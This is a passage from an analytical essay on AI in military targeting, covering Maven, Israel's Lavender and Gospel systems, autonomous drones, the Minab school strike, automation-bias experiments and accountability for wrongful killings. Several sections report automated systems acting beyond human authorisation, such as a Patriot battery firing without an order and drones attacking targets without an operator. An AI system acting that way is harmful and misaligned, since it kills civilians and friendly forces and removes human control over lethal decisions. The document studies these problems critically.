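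Military Times reports that Anthropic's Claude, used inside Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Such a draft may save a lawyer time, but it adds no facts about the target. If the intelligence record describes a building as a military headquarters, a justification drafted from that record will describe it the same way.

### Gospel and Lavender

The systems that the Israeli army has used in Gaza bear more directly on the legal question of who may be attacked. Gospel lists structures to attack, including tunnels and the family homes of suspected militants. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. A third system, Where's Daddy?, tracks mobile phones and alerts officers when somebody marked as a target enters a particular place, reportedly often the family home.

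Human Rights Watch (2024) gives the clearest technical account of Lavender, although it could not inspect the system or document when and where the army used any of these tools. It relies partly on a presentation from February 2023 by an officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, who described a tool for "finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or something built on the same technology, a method called *positive unlabelled learning*. It works roughly like this:

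1. The army supplies data about people it already suspects of belonging to an armed group.
2. The software looks for characteristics that these people share.
3. It searches the rest of the population, whose status nobody has labelled, for people with the same characteristics, and gives each a score.
4. Officers set the score above which the army can mark somebody as a target.

The method is useful when a few confirmed examples exist and nobody has checked the rest. Its main weakness in this setting is that it leaves the rest unchecked, so it doesn't give testers the group of known civilians they need to measure how often the software flags civilians.

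The shared characteristics may also have innocent explanations. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, suggests several characteristics that might raise suspicion, such as being in a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. On 13 October 2023, Israel ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes. If Lavender still treated a change of address as suspicious after that, that sign applied to a large part of the population. No outsider knows whether it did, or whether engineers corrected for it.

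The best-known numbers come from the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The *Guardian* published a similar account but used the same six sources, as The Conversation points out, so it doesn't independently confirm the numbers. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the sources, reports their claims that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people, that intelligence officials knew it was only 90% accurate in identifying militants, and that its training data included some civil defence workers. The 20-second reviews come from the same investigation. In the extract that Longreads (2024) reprints, the officer who gave that figure also said that people often served as a "rubber stamp".

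The 90% could be the share of people on the list who were militants, or the share of Gaza's militants that the software found. In the first case, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who weren't militants. In the second, the figure wouldn't show how many other people were on the list, and there could be far more than 3,700. Either way, the result also depends on how the army defined a militant when it checked.

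The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the *Guardian* in writing that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces may attack. It says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

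The army's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, which described a tool that made such predictions. The army also says its orders require independent verification, but the officers said that, early in the war, nobody required them to look at the intelligence behind Lavender's choices. The army has not published records of the reviews, which would show who is right. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the army does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets in large numbers. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence suggests the army was more concerned with speed than accuracy, but warns that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

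In its response, the IDF also says that members of Hamas's military wing are lawful targets, as are people who take a direct part in hostilities. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed clerks and police officers, who would have had many contacts with its fighters. A program that looks for association with Hamas may reliably find such people without determining whether they are lawful targets under the army's own test. Human Rights Watch adds that a high score reverses the law's presumption that a person is a civilian.

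According to the officers, Lavender produced the scores, but people made nearly all the decisions that made those scores lethal. They chose the training examples, set the threshold and approved the strikes. Gospel proposed buildings as targets in a similar way, and people decided to include family homes in its target categories.

### Drones that find targets for themselves

As with warships, recognising a tank or a radar usually settles most of the question of whether it may lawfully be attacked, so software that looks for them has an easier task. In a short essay on Ukraine and Gaza, *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”* (Issues in Science and Technology), Suchman writes that Ukrainian technologists confirmed in October 2023 that their drones could identify and target 64 types of Russian "military objects" without an operator. She asks how anyone could check the assumptions behind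 such systems. The question is more pressing when the targets are people than when they are tanks, although a list of 64 types may well include some, such as trucks, that civilians also use.

Other Ukrainian manufacturers describe a more limited use. In March 2026 every drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final decision to an operator. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, said the software helps find the target but a person orders the strike, in order to protect civilians. He also said automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets on the front line because the rest are camouflaged.

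Matviyuk's estimate concerns missed targets, so it is evidence about how useful the drones are militarily. It doesn't show how often a drone picks out the wrong target, which matters more for civilians. He expects automatic targeting to work better in large offensives, when vehicles move in the open, and his company is working towards drones that need their operators less and less.

Evidence about Russian drones is weaker. Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, could search for and select targets by itself. This is an enemy's account of what the drone can do, and it does not prove that the V2U has killed anyone without an operator choosing the target.

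People sent Kargu-2s, small Turkish attack drones, after retreating soldiers in Libya in 2020, but it is unknown whether the drones then chose their own targets. News reports have credited the Kargu-2 with the first autonomous killing. They drew on a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts, which said that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had hunted down the soldiers using remotely piloted drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. The panel described the autonomous weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed after choosing the target itself. The manufacturer, STM, said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button.

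### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Counts differ, but the strike killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November. Most of what is known comes from unnamed officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg.

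The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, reports the officials' account that satellite images had for years shown walls between the school and the compound, separate entrances and a playground. An American analyst noted some of these changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility in 2026.

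Maven drew on this intelligence. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the preparation that had taken hours in earlier wars. Some staff expected the software to detect out-of-date intelligence. The Pentagon had cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and nobody from those teams had reviewed the site. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

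The published evidence doesn't show that AI chose the school, or even that Maven malfunctioned. People classified the site, failed to update the record, set the pace of the campaign and approved the strike. Maven organised their information and made the pace easier to sustain. Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm whom O'Connor interviewed, says that such deaths often result from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies existing military tasks can speed up these errors.

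The strike closely fits Suchman's argument. The missiles hit the place planners had chosen, and the database was right that a building stood there. But the planners were wrong about what the building was for. It was a school, and a more accurate missile would still have hit it.

### Software that looks for civilians

Minab also supports the case for better software. The playground outside the building was a sign that it might be a school, and recognizing that sign didn't require judging a stranger's intentions. Image recognition can find playgrounds, so it may be better at spotting reasons to cancel an attack than at finding people to kill.

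Suppose an army proposes 1,000 buildings as targets and ten of them are schools or clinics. A program that looks for signs of civilian use flags nine of the ten, along with 10% of the other 990 buildings, which makes 99 false alarms. The proportion of false alarms is far worse than in the earlier example, but here a false alarm means only that an analyst takes another look. At half an hour per building, checking all 108 flagged buildings would take 54 hours, or about one eight-hour shift for seven analysts. The program would still miss one school or clinic, and planners might become more confident that this building was a valid target because the program did not flag it.

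After the strike, Palantir added tools of this kind to Maven. They re-examine the intelligence for inconsistencies and for anything that would rule out a target. One unnamed person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. This is encouraging but very weak evidence, since the source gave no number and did not say whether anyone had cancelled a strike as a result.

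Data meant to protect civilians can also mislead. Early in the Gaza war, the Israeli army divided the territory into 620 blocks and used the locations of more than a million mobile phones to estimate how many people had left each one. Officers told journalists that these estimates influenced what the army could do in each area and which weapons it could use. But Israel had cut Gaza's electricity, and Human Rights Watch warns that people could not always charge their phones. A block could therefore look almost empty while many families were still there.

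To find out whether these tools reduce harm, an army has to investigate what its strikes did and compare the results with and without the software. Lewis told O'Connor that checking afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made the decision, and that armed forces rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm. US Central Command, which ran the American campaign in the Iran war, had a team of ten people assessing civilian casualties. The Pentagon cut it to one person in February 2026, the month the war began.

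## Do operators and commanders rely on machines too much?

When critics warn that software may pick the wrong targets, armed forces usually reply that a person makes the final decision. That is reassuring only if the person would notice a wrong target and reject it.

Automation bias means checking a machine's output too little, and it takes two forms. If software marks a bus as an army truck and an analyst approves the attack even though she can see rows of passengers, she makes an error of *commission*. If the software misses a real rocket launcher and she overlooks it because nothing on the screen draws her attention, she makes an error of *omission*. The opposite of automation bias is *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. For example, an air-defence crew might ignore a correct warning and be killed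 as a result.

Nobody can tell whether an operator relies on a machine too much or too little without knowing which of its recommendations were right. An operator who accepts 95 of 100 recommendations has made no mistakes if the five she refused were the only wrong ones. If all 100 were right, she wrongly refused five, and if 30 were wrong, she accepted at least 25 wrong ones.

A more accurate machine can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, reported that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 500 correct outputs in a row learns to see checking as a waste of time. A commander in MacKenzie's certainty trough, who uses a system but never tested it, also hears little that would make her start checking again.

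### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with Iran's air force. About seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at the Airbus, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain had a little under four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

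The ship's Aegis system had tracked the aircraft correctly. Its recordings, which Navy investigators later studied, show it climbing steadily through about 12,000 feet at less than 400 knots and transmitting a civilian identification code. But the crew believed an F-14 fighter was descending towards them and gaining speed.

The crew's belief that the airliner was a fighter probably began with a stray signal. An operator checking the aircraft's identity picked up a military code, most likely from another plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because his equipment was still pointed at the airfield after the airliner had left. Somebody called out that it was an F-14. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetable and missed it. One officer warned that it might be a commercial flight, but others kept reporting that it was descending.

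The display made that last mistake easier to make. The large screens in the control room showed the aircraft's position and course but not whether it was climbing or descending. To find out, operators had to compare successive altitude readings on a small panel in the middle of a gun battle.

The Navy's inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. It blamed stress and the scenario fulfilment that Arkin also mentions.

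In *Trapped in the Net* (1997), Gene Rochlin, who studied how organisations run hazardous technology, objects to separating a sound machine from a faulty crew in this way and treats them as one system. Naval officers speak of "having the bubble", which means holding a single mental picture of everything happening around the ship. The crew of the *Vincennes* had to form that picture in a closed room, from screens and headsets. Their equipment was built mainly for battles against Soviet forces on the open ocean, but in the Gulf airliners and fighters shared the same airspace. They also knew the danger of hesitating, since a year earlier the crew of the USS *Stark* had failed to fire on an Iraqi jet whose missiles then killed 37 of them.

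Rochlin's account explains why several trained people made compatible mistakes at once, which "human error" does not. A comparison with the frigate USS *Sides* supports him. The *Sides* was nearby with much less advanced equipment, and its captain judged that the aircraft was no threat. But the *Sides* was not in the gun battle, so this one comparison can't show that the simpler equipment made the difference.

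*What is Human in Judgment?* presents the *Vincennes* shooting as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. This overstates what Aegis did. It held the correct altitude, speed and civilian code, but people had to work out from these what the aircraft was. The crew misread correct data and gave weight to a misleading signal that had also come through their equipment, which is different from rejecting a machine's advice. The shooting is therefore poor evidence that crews trust machines too much, and only slightly better evidence that they trust them too little.

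### Patriot in 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot crews made a different kind of mistake by believing a display that was wrong. On 23 March, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself to friendly forces was not working, so the battery's electronic query got no answer. The crew believed a missile was heading for their radar and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen.

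Britain's official inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for recognising such a missile were so broad that a friendly jet could meet them. The battery lacked the communications links that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The US Army had also trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

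On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The display had shown a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the soldiers had only seconds to respond. According to later accounts, a commander told a battery to ready its launchers as a precaution. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready, although nobody had ordered it to.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two shootings as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started the cascade, and an organisational habit of leaving the equipment on its automatic settings contributed to it.

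Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, so even a low error rate could give Patriot crews a large share of false targets, just as it can fill a list of suspects with civilians. A review by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 friendly flights in the war, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of the "missiles" on the screens would be friendly aircraft. Crews had trained mainly for heavy missile attacks, so they had little reason to expect such a high share of false ones.

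John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootings for the Army and blamed an uncritical trust in automation, which he traced more to the organisation than to individual soldiers. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that automation turns a crew from operators into monitors, who have little to do for hours and must then judge within seconds whether the machine is right. People do this badly, and they need deep expertise to do it at all. But the Army had reasoned that its crews could manage with less training because the machine handled most of the tasks.

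A general order to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado, if the Patriot crew had then held fire for a few more seconds. It would not have helped on the *Vincennes*, where the crew needed to pay more attention to what their equipment had recorded.

### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Accidents show what can happen but not how often, because nobody investigates the thousands of times crews relied on a machine and were right. Psychologists and political scientists have tried to measure reliance directly. Much of their evidence comes from civilians, but the two newest experiments studied military personnel or people training to join the military.

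*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, describes experiments with a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage, rather than the automation bias that people commonly fear. When the system explained its recommendations, the aversion weakened and people evaluated them more thoughtfully.

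This is the most relevant result so far, because the participants and the screen both resemble the real ones. It counts against the idea that soldiers will automatically approve whatever a computer suggests. But a real workload is harder to reproduce in an experiment than a screen. Participants who know researchers are watching and have a few strikes to consider may be more careful than officers in the second month of a war with hundreds of names to clear each day. Reluctance to follow an algorithm also does not show that people are good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

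*What is Human in Judgment?* compares people's answers with the correct ones. In May 2025 its three authors, one of whom works at West Point, tested 236 cadets there. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all 25 or younger with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Each person saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. An adviser then gave an opinion, which was randomly right or wrong, and the person could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as an AI algorithm in some rounds and a human analyst in others.

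In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These figures understate the danger of bad advice because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets would follow it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

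The figures for aversion are much higher, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, but they are probably misleading. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it, so a cadet who already agreed with the AI could not count as following it. The paper describes limiting the analysis to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the analysis appears to include nearly all the AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer, and the analysis includes 516. Many of the "rejections" may therefore have been agreements. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

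The gap in automation bias looks more robust, though its cause is uncertain. The paper suggests that West Point's training helps. Cadets also scored 77% in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the analysis adjusted for practice scores. But the groups also differed in nationality and in the year they took the test, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

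Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when they said it was still being tested. The public made almost no distinction. The researchers regard the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust, which it would be if such descriptions were accurate. But in the experiment, the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other one. An army that exaggerates its test results could therefore raise its officers' reliance on a system without improving the system.

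### Experiments with civilians

The 702 members of the public came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study of 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. To find out how experience with AI affects reliance on it, Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's familiarity with AI, knowledge of it and practical experience, then recorded how often people changed their answers when an AI adviser gave an opinion.

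People with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On this interpretation, beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and experts know when to question it.

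The pattern is plausible, but the rate of switching measures influence rather than error, since people also switch when good advice corrects a mistake. There is also little data at the expert end of the curve, because only 25 people in the whole sample answered both AI questions correctly. When the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, people switched most often for a human analyst rather than an AI.

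Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. They ran one experiment with 135 people in a university laboratory and another with 423 people online, none of them chosen for military experience. Each trial of the simulated drone mission worked like this:

1. Eight aerial pictures flashed past for 0.65 seconds each, every one with a symbol for enemies or civilians.
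2. One picture came back without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed at random.
4. The participant chose again, and then decided whether to fire a missile.

The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot introduced itself as fallible. Even so, when the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% online. In the laboratory, 72.1% of first answers were correct, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

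Making the robot more humanlike hardly changed its influence. A life-sized humanoid had no more influence than its image on a screen, and a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box still changed people's minds in 65.1% of disagreements. People who rated the robot as more intelligent followed it more often. When the robot agreed with people, their confidence rose by about 16 percentage points, even though it agreed at random and so gave no evidence that they were right.

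Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately made the task unlike real targeting. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they couldn't discover that its advice was worthless. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison. People might have deferred just as readily to a confident stranger, in which case the experiment would have measured how people treat advice from any source when they are unsure.

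Self-doubt also helps to explain why the experiments disagree. Holbrook's laboratory participants who kept their answers had started out 66% confident on average, and those who changed them had started at 49%. Among Horowitz and Kahn's respondents, people who got every practice round wrong switched on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. The West Point figures come from rounds in which cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide and see the answer. An officer looking at a name, a score and a summary of phone records can't check the answer that way, so she is closer to the people trying to remember a symbol they had seen for 0.65 seconds, though her training may make her more willing to disagree with the machine.

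### What officers report about their trust

Surveys measure trust, which differs from reliance because an officer can distrust a system and still act on its output. The political scientist Paul Lushenko has run several surveys with American officers. His *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) uses a conjoint experiment to examine trust in AI that helps leaders make strategic decisions. In this kind of experiment, people judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters. According to a conference abstract for the same research, *AI, Trust, and the War-Room* (2025), the survey took place in October 2023 with an elite sample from the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The participants' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

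Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* describes an earlier survey experiment that varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced battlefield technologies, including how armed forces would use them, for what outcomes and under what oversight. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reported for the Brookings Institution that service members generally questioned the merits of working with such machines in a hypothetical war against a comparable power. Officers in this line of research could also support adopting a technology they did not trust.

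These attitudes are sensible and fit the aversion in *Black Box Warfare*, but they are weak evidence of how people behave under pressure. The same caution applies to *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions. Participants who had a robot adviser often doubted its moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly, though people seldom describe their own conduct as blind. Holbrook's participants might well have said they changed their minds because the robot seemed competent.

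### What a human reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer checks every name on the hypothetical list of 18,900, on which software had put 9,000 fighters and 9,900 other people. Using evidence that the software didn't have, she keeps 95% of the fighters and mistakenly keeps 20% of the others. That leaves 8,550 fighters and 1,980 others, so her check raises the share of fighters from about 48% to 81%.

Now suppose she has too little time and approves 90% of the names unchecked. She reviews the remaining 10% as carefully as before. The list then contains 8,955 fighters and 9,108 others, so about 50% are fighters.

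| Review | Fighters approved | Others approved | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| One reviewer checks every name | 8,550 | 1,980 | 81% |
| One reviewer checks one name in ten | 8,955 | 9,108 | 50% |
| Two independent reviewers check every name | 8,123 | 396 | 95% |

An official could truthfully say that a human approved every target in both cases, although the hurried reviewer prevented only 792 of the 9,900 possible wrongful attacks and the careful one prevented 7,920.

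Carefully reviewing the list would take 9,450 hours at half an hour a name, compared with 105 hours at 20 seconds a name. Armies buy these systems partly to save staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that with the Maven system, 20 people in an American corps achieved targeting performance comparable to a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. Cutting staff may remove tedious work, but it also removes people who might have noticed something wrong.

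It is still disputed whether Israeli officers reviewed targets in a hurry. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites later work by the *Washington Post* and says the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. It attributes the use of Lavender to the levels of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If so, a person still made the main decision, but made it in advance for the whole list, and a careful reviewer applying that standard would have approved many of the same names.

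An army could test whether its reviewers are careful or hurried by adding names whose status investigators already know, then counting how many of the known civilians the reviewers approve as targets. This would be a better test than the approval rate alone. In the example, the careful reviewer approves 56% of the names and the hurried one 96%, but a high rate might also mean that the list is unusually accurate.

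Even perfect human review would address only part of the concern about systems that recommend targets. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes how these systems influence people's responses to a recommendation from how they can give an army more lawful targets and let it attack them faster. A reviewer who removes every civilian from the target list may still approve far more attacks than the army could have planned by hand, and each attack carries a risk to people nearby.

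### Training, explanations and delay

Governments have mostly proposed training. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve such systems so that they understand the systems' limits and are less prone to automation bias. The West Point results are the best evidence that this could work, but they compare cadets with outsiders rather than trained cadets with untrained ones. The cadets were also better only at rejecting wrong advice, and not measurably better at accepting right advice.

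If people with a moderate background in AI rely on it most, as Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests, a two-hour introduction could even do harm by moving sceptical beginners into that group. For air defence, Hawley recommended long practice that builds real expertise, which requires far more resources than a briefing on cognitive bias.

Displays could help people judge when a machine is likely to be wrong. An arrow for climb or descent would have given the *Vincennes* crew information they badly needed. *Black Box Warfare* supports adding explanations because they led soldiers to think harder about recommendations. But the explanations also made soldiers less averse to the algorithm, which helps only when the algorithm is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2025 review that found that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who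 know little about AI.

Operators can also rely too much on a machine when its reasoning is hidden. In *We Don't Serve Their Kind Here*, Konaev cites research in which operators came to accept a machine's solutions without question as it became harder to see what had produced them. She contrasts this with Roff and Danks, who expect soldiers to trust a system less when they can't understand it. Both may be right, because a soldier who can't follow a machine's reasoning might distrust it but have no grounds for overruling it.

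A displayed probability, such as "83%", is only as useful as it is accurate. The confidence score on the Air Force's targeting program, for example, was far too high. None of these experiments tested whether soldiers reject more wrong targets when a screen shows an accurate probability, though that would be fairly simple to test.

Enforced delay has some experimental support outside war. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others on *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept advice. The software might withhold its recommendation until the user has reached a view, or give it only on request. This reduced overtrust when people were planning healthy meals. The Tornado shooting suggests that a pause can matter in combat too, since the aircraft's symbol would probably have changed if the crew had waited. But if a real missile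 were a minute away, the same pause could kill the crew, so delay suits planned attacks on buildings much better than air defence.

Delay also helps only if people spend it on the decision at hand. An officer who must wait five minutes before pressing a button may use the time for the next four files. The more promising feature of cognitive forcing is that the analyst commits to a judgement before seeing the machine's. But Holbrook's participants gave their own answer first and still abandoned it in most cases where the machine disagreed. Answering first may help only if people have evidence to support their answer.

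In the table, adding a second reviewer raises the share of fighters to 95%. Like the vote among drones, this result assumes that the two make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both read the same intelligence file. If the second reviewer also sees that a colleague has already approved the name, she may hardly look. There seems to be no experiment with second reviewers of military targets, so the case for them rests on arithmetic and on practice elsewhere. The captain of the *Sides*, a second reviewer of a kind, reached the right conclusion about Flight 655 but had no way to stop the *Vincennes* from firing.

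All of these remedies apply after the machine has produced its answer. Modern War Institute's *Designing lethal decisions* argues that human overrides at this stage are the least reliable way to fix an algorithm's errors, because time is short, information is incomplete and the decision is often irreversible. If that is right, armies would do better to have reviewers work earlier, on questions such as whom to include in the training data and how high to set the threshold. They would still need a late check, because a family might move into a targeted house months after the threshold is set.

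### Bode on distributed agency

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, doubts that armies can solve this by improving the people who use the machines. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from January 2025, she defines agency as the capacity to decide and act, and argues that it is *distributed* between people and machines. Like Suchman and Weber, she thinks it arises from the interaction between the two.

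Military planners often treat humans and machines separately. A British concept note from 2018 assigns tasks according to what each does best. Engineers have criticised this approach for decades, because giving one part of a job to a machine changes the part left to people. Patriot's designers gave the machine the fast calculations and left people to supervise. Supervising turned out to be a new and difficult task, and the crews' old skills prepared them poorly for it.

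Bode places the ways people and machines share decisions on a spectrum, from those that leave more room for human judgement to those in which the machine's output largely determines the decision. Time pressure, stress and too much data all give the machine's output more influence. In some air-defence systems, people have only seconds to authorise an attack, which she thinks makes it impossible to assess the target critically. The systems are also connected, so an officer may approve a target that one program proposed, using data that a second program sorted and a third extracted from video. At each step, the people involved may assume that somebody else has checked.

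Bode's view explains why the same person might question a machine's advice in an experiment but approve it automatically at work. It also implies that better training alone may not restore that person's judgement. An officer who has learned all about automation bias, but still has only 20 seconds and one summary to go on, can do little with that knowledge except refuse. Bode recommends training, along with mapping where people and machines interact and deciding which tasks can safely rely more on the machine. She suggests that sorting data is a better candidate than nominating targets.

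The experiments qualify this a little, because people facing the same screen behaved differently depending on their skill, confidence and opinion of the machine. Bode's spectrum also has no scale, so it is hard to tell whether a particular headquarters has moved too far along it. An army could build one from the known-civilian test by giving trained reviewers half an hour for each name, then ten minutes, then one minute, and recording how many known civilians they approve at each speed. The limit would be the speed at which reviewers stop catching errors despite their training.

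## Who answers for a wrongful killing, and who sets the limits?

An army that gives its reviewers one minute per name, knowing how many civilians they approve at that speed, has accepted some wrongful deaths in advance. It is less obvious who should answer for them. Than, summarizing Liu's review, writes that automated decisions in war have important ethical consequences because machines are not accountable for what they decide. That is hard to dispute, since a missile can't explain its decision to a court or be punished for it. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, adopted a guiding principle that humans must stay responsible for decisions to use weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. But the principle doesn't settle which humans are responsible, and each of them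 may have a fair excuse.

### Tracing one strike

In a hypothetical case, an army buys a drone that searches for military trucks and attacks them without waiting for human approval. A programmer at the supplier trained its software on pictures of trucks. The army's testers tested it on open roads in dry weather and reported that they had not tried it on farm tracks. Months later, customers complain that the drone misses trucks, so the supplier lowers the software's confidence threshold and mentions the change on the ninth page of its release notes. A commander sends the drone over 60 square kilometres of farmland for four hours during the harvest. An operator watching twelve such drones has five seconds to cancel an attack. The drone hits a lorry and kills eleven farm workers.

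| Who | Part in the strike | What would make them answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Trained the software to recognise trucks | Hiding a known fault |
| Tester | Approved the drone for dry, open roads | Claiming more than the trials showed |
| Supplier | Lowered the threshold | Failing to give a clear warning |
| Commander | Chose the weapon, place and time | Launching without checking who used the tracks |
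| Operator | Did not cancel the attack | Ignoring a sign she had time to act on |
| State | Bought the drone and ordered the campaign | A breach of the law by its forces |

In her chapter for Bächle and Bareis's volume, Suchman takes up a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas drew in the 1980s, during an argument about missile defence. Software is *correct* if it does what its specification requires, but somebody still has to judge whether the specification fits the situation. The programmer can answer for the software's correctness, but has a good excuse for not accounting for this harvest, because nobody at the supplier could have known about it.

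The commander had more choice than anyone else. People who use autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Not knowing might help her at a criminal trial, because the International Criminal Court can convict someone of attacking civilians only if that person intentionally directed the attack at them. But she accepted that uncertainty when she chose a weapon that would search farmland for four hours. The laws of war also required her to take feasible precautions, and she could surely have asked about the harvest.

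The state is the easiest to hold responsible, because it answers for what its armed forces do and nobody has to prove what a particular officer was thinking. For example, after a US Navy ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian dead without accepting legal liability. No court decided who was to blame. The settlement ended Iran's case, and an American appeals court had already dismissed a suit by families against the US government and companies that helped build Aegis in 1992, because US law bars claims over combat operations in wartime. The Navy court-martialled nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his period in command.

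### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, thinks that with some weapons there would be nobody to blame. The phrase *responsibility gap* comes from Andreas Matthias, who used it in 2004 for machines that learn and so behave in ways their makers can't foresee. Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. A war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
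2. The programmers are not responsible for choices they could not predict, particularly if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong target.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because her orders did not determine which target the weapon chose.
4. The weapon itself can't be responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Armies therefore should not use such weapons.

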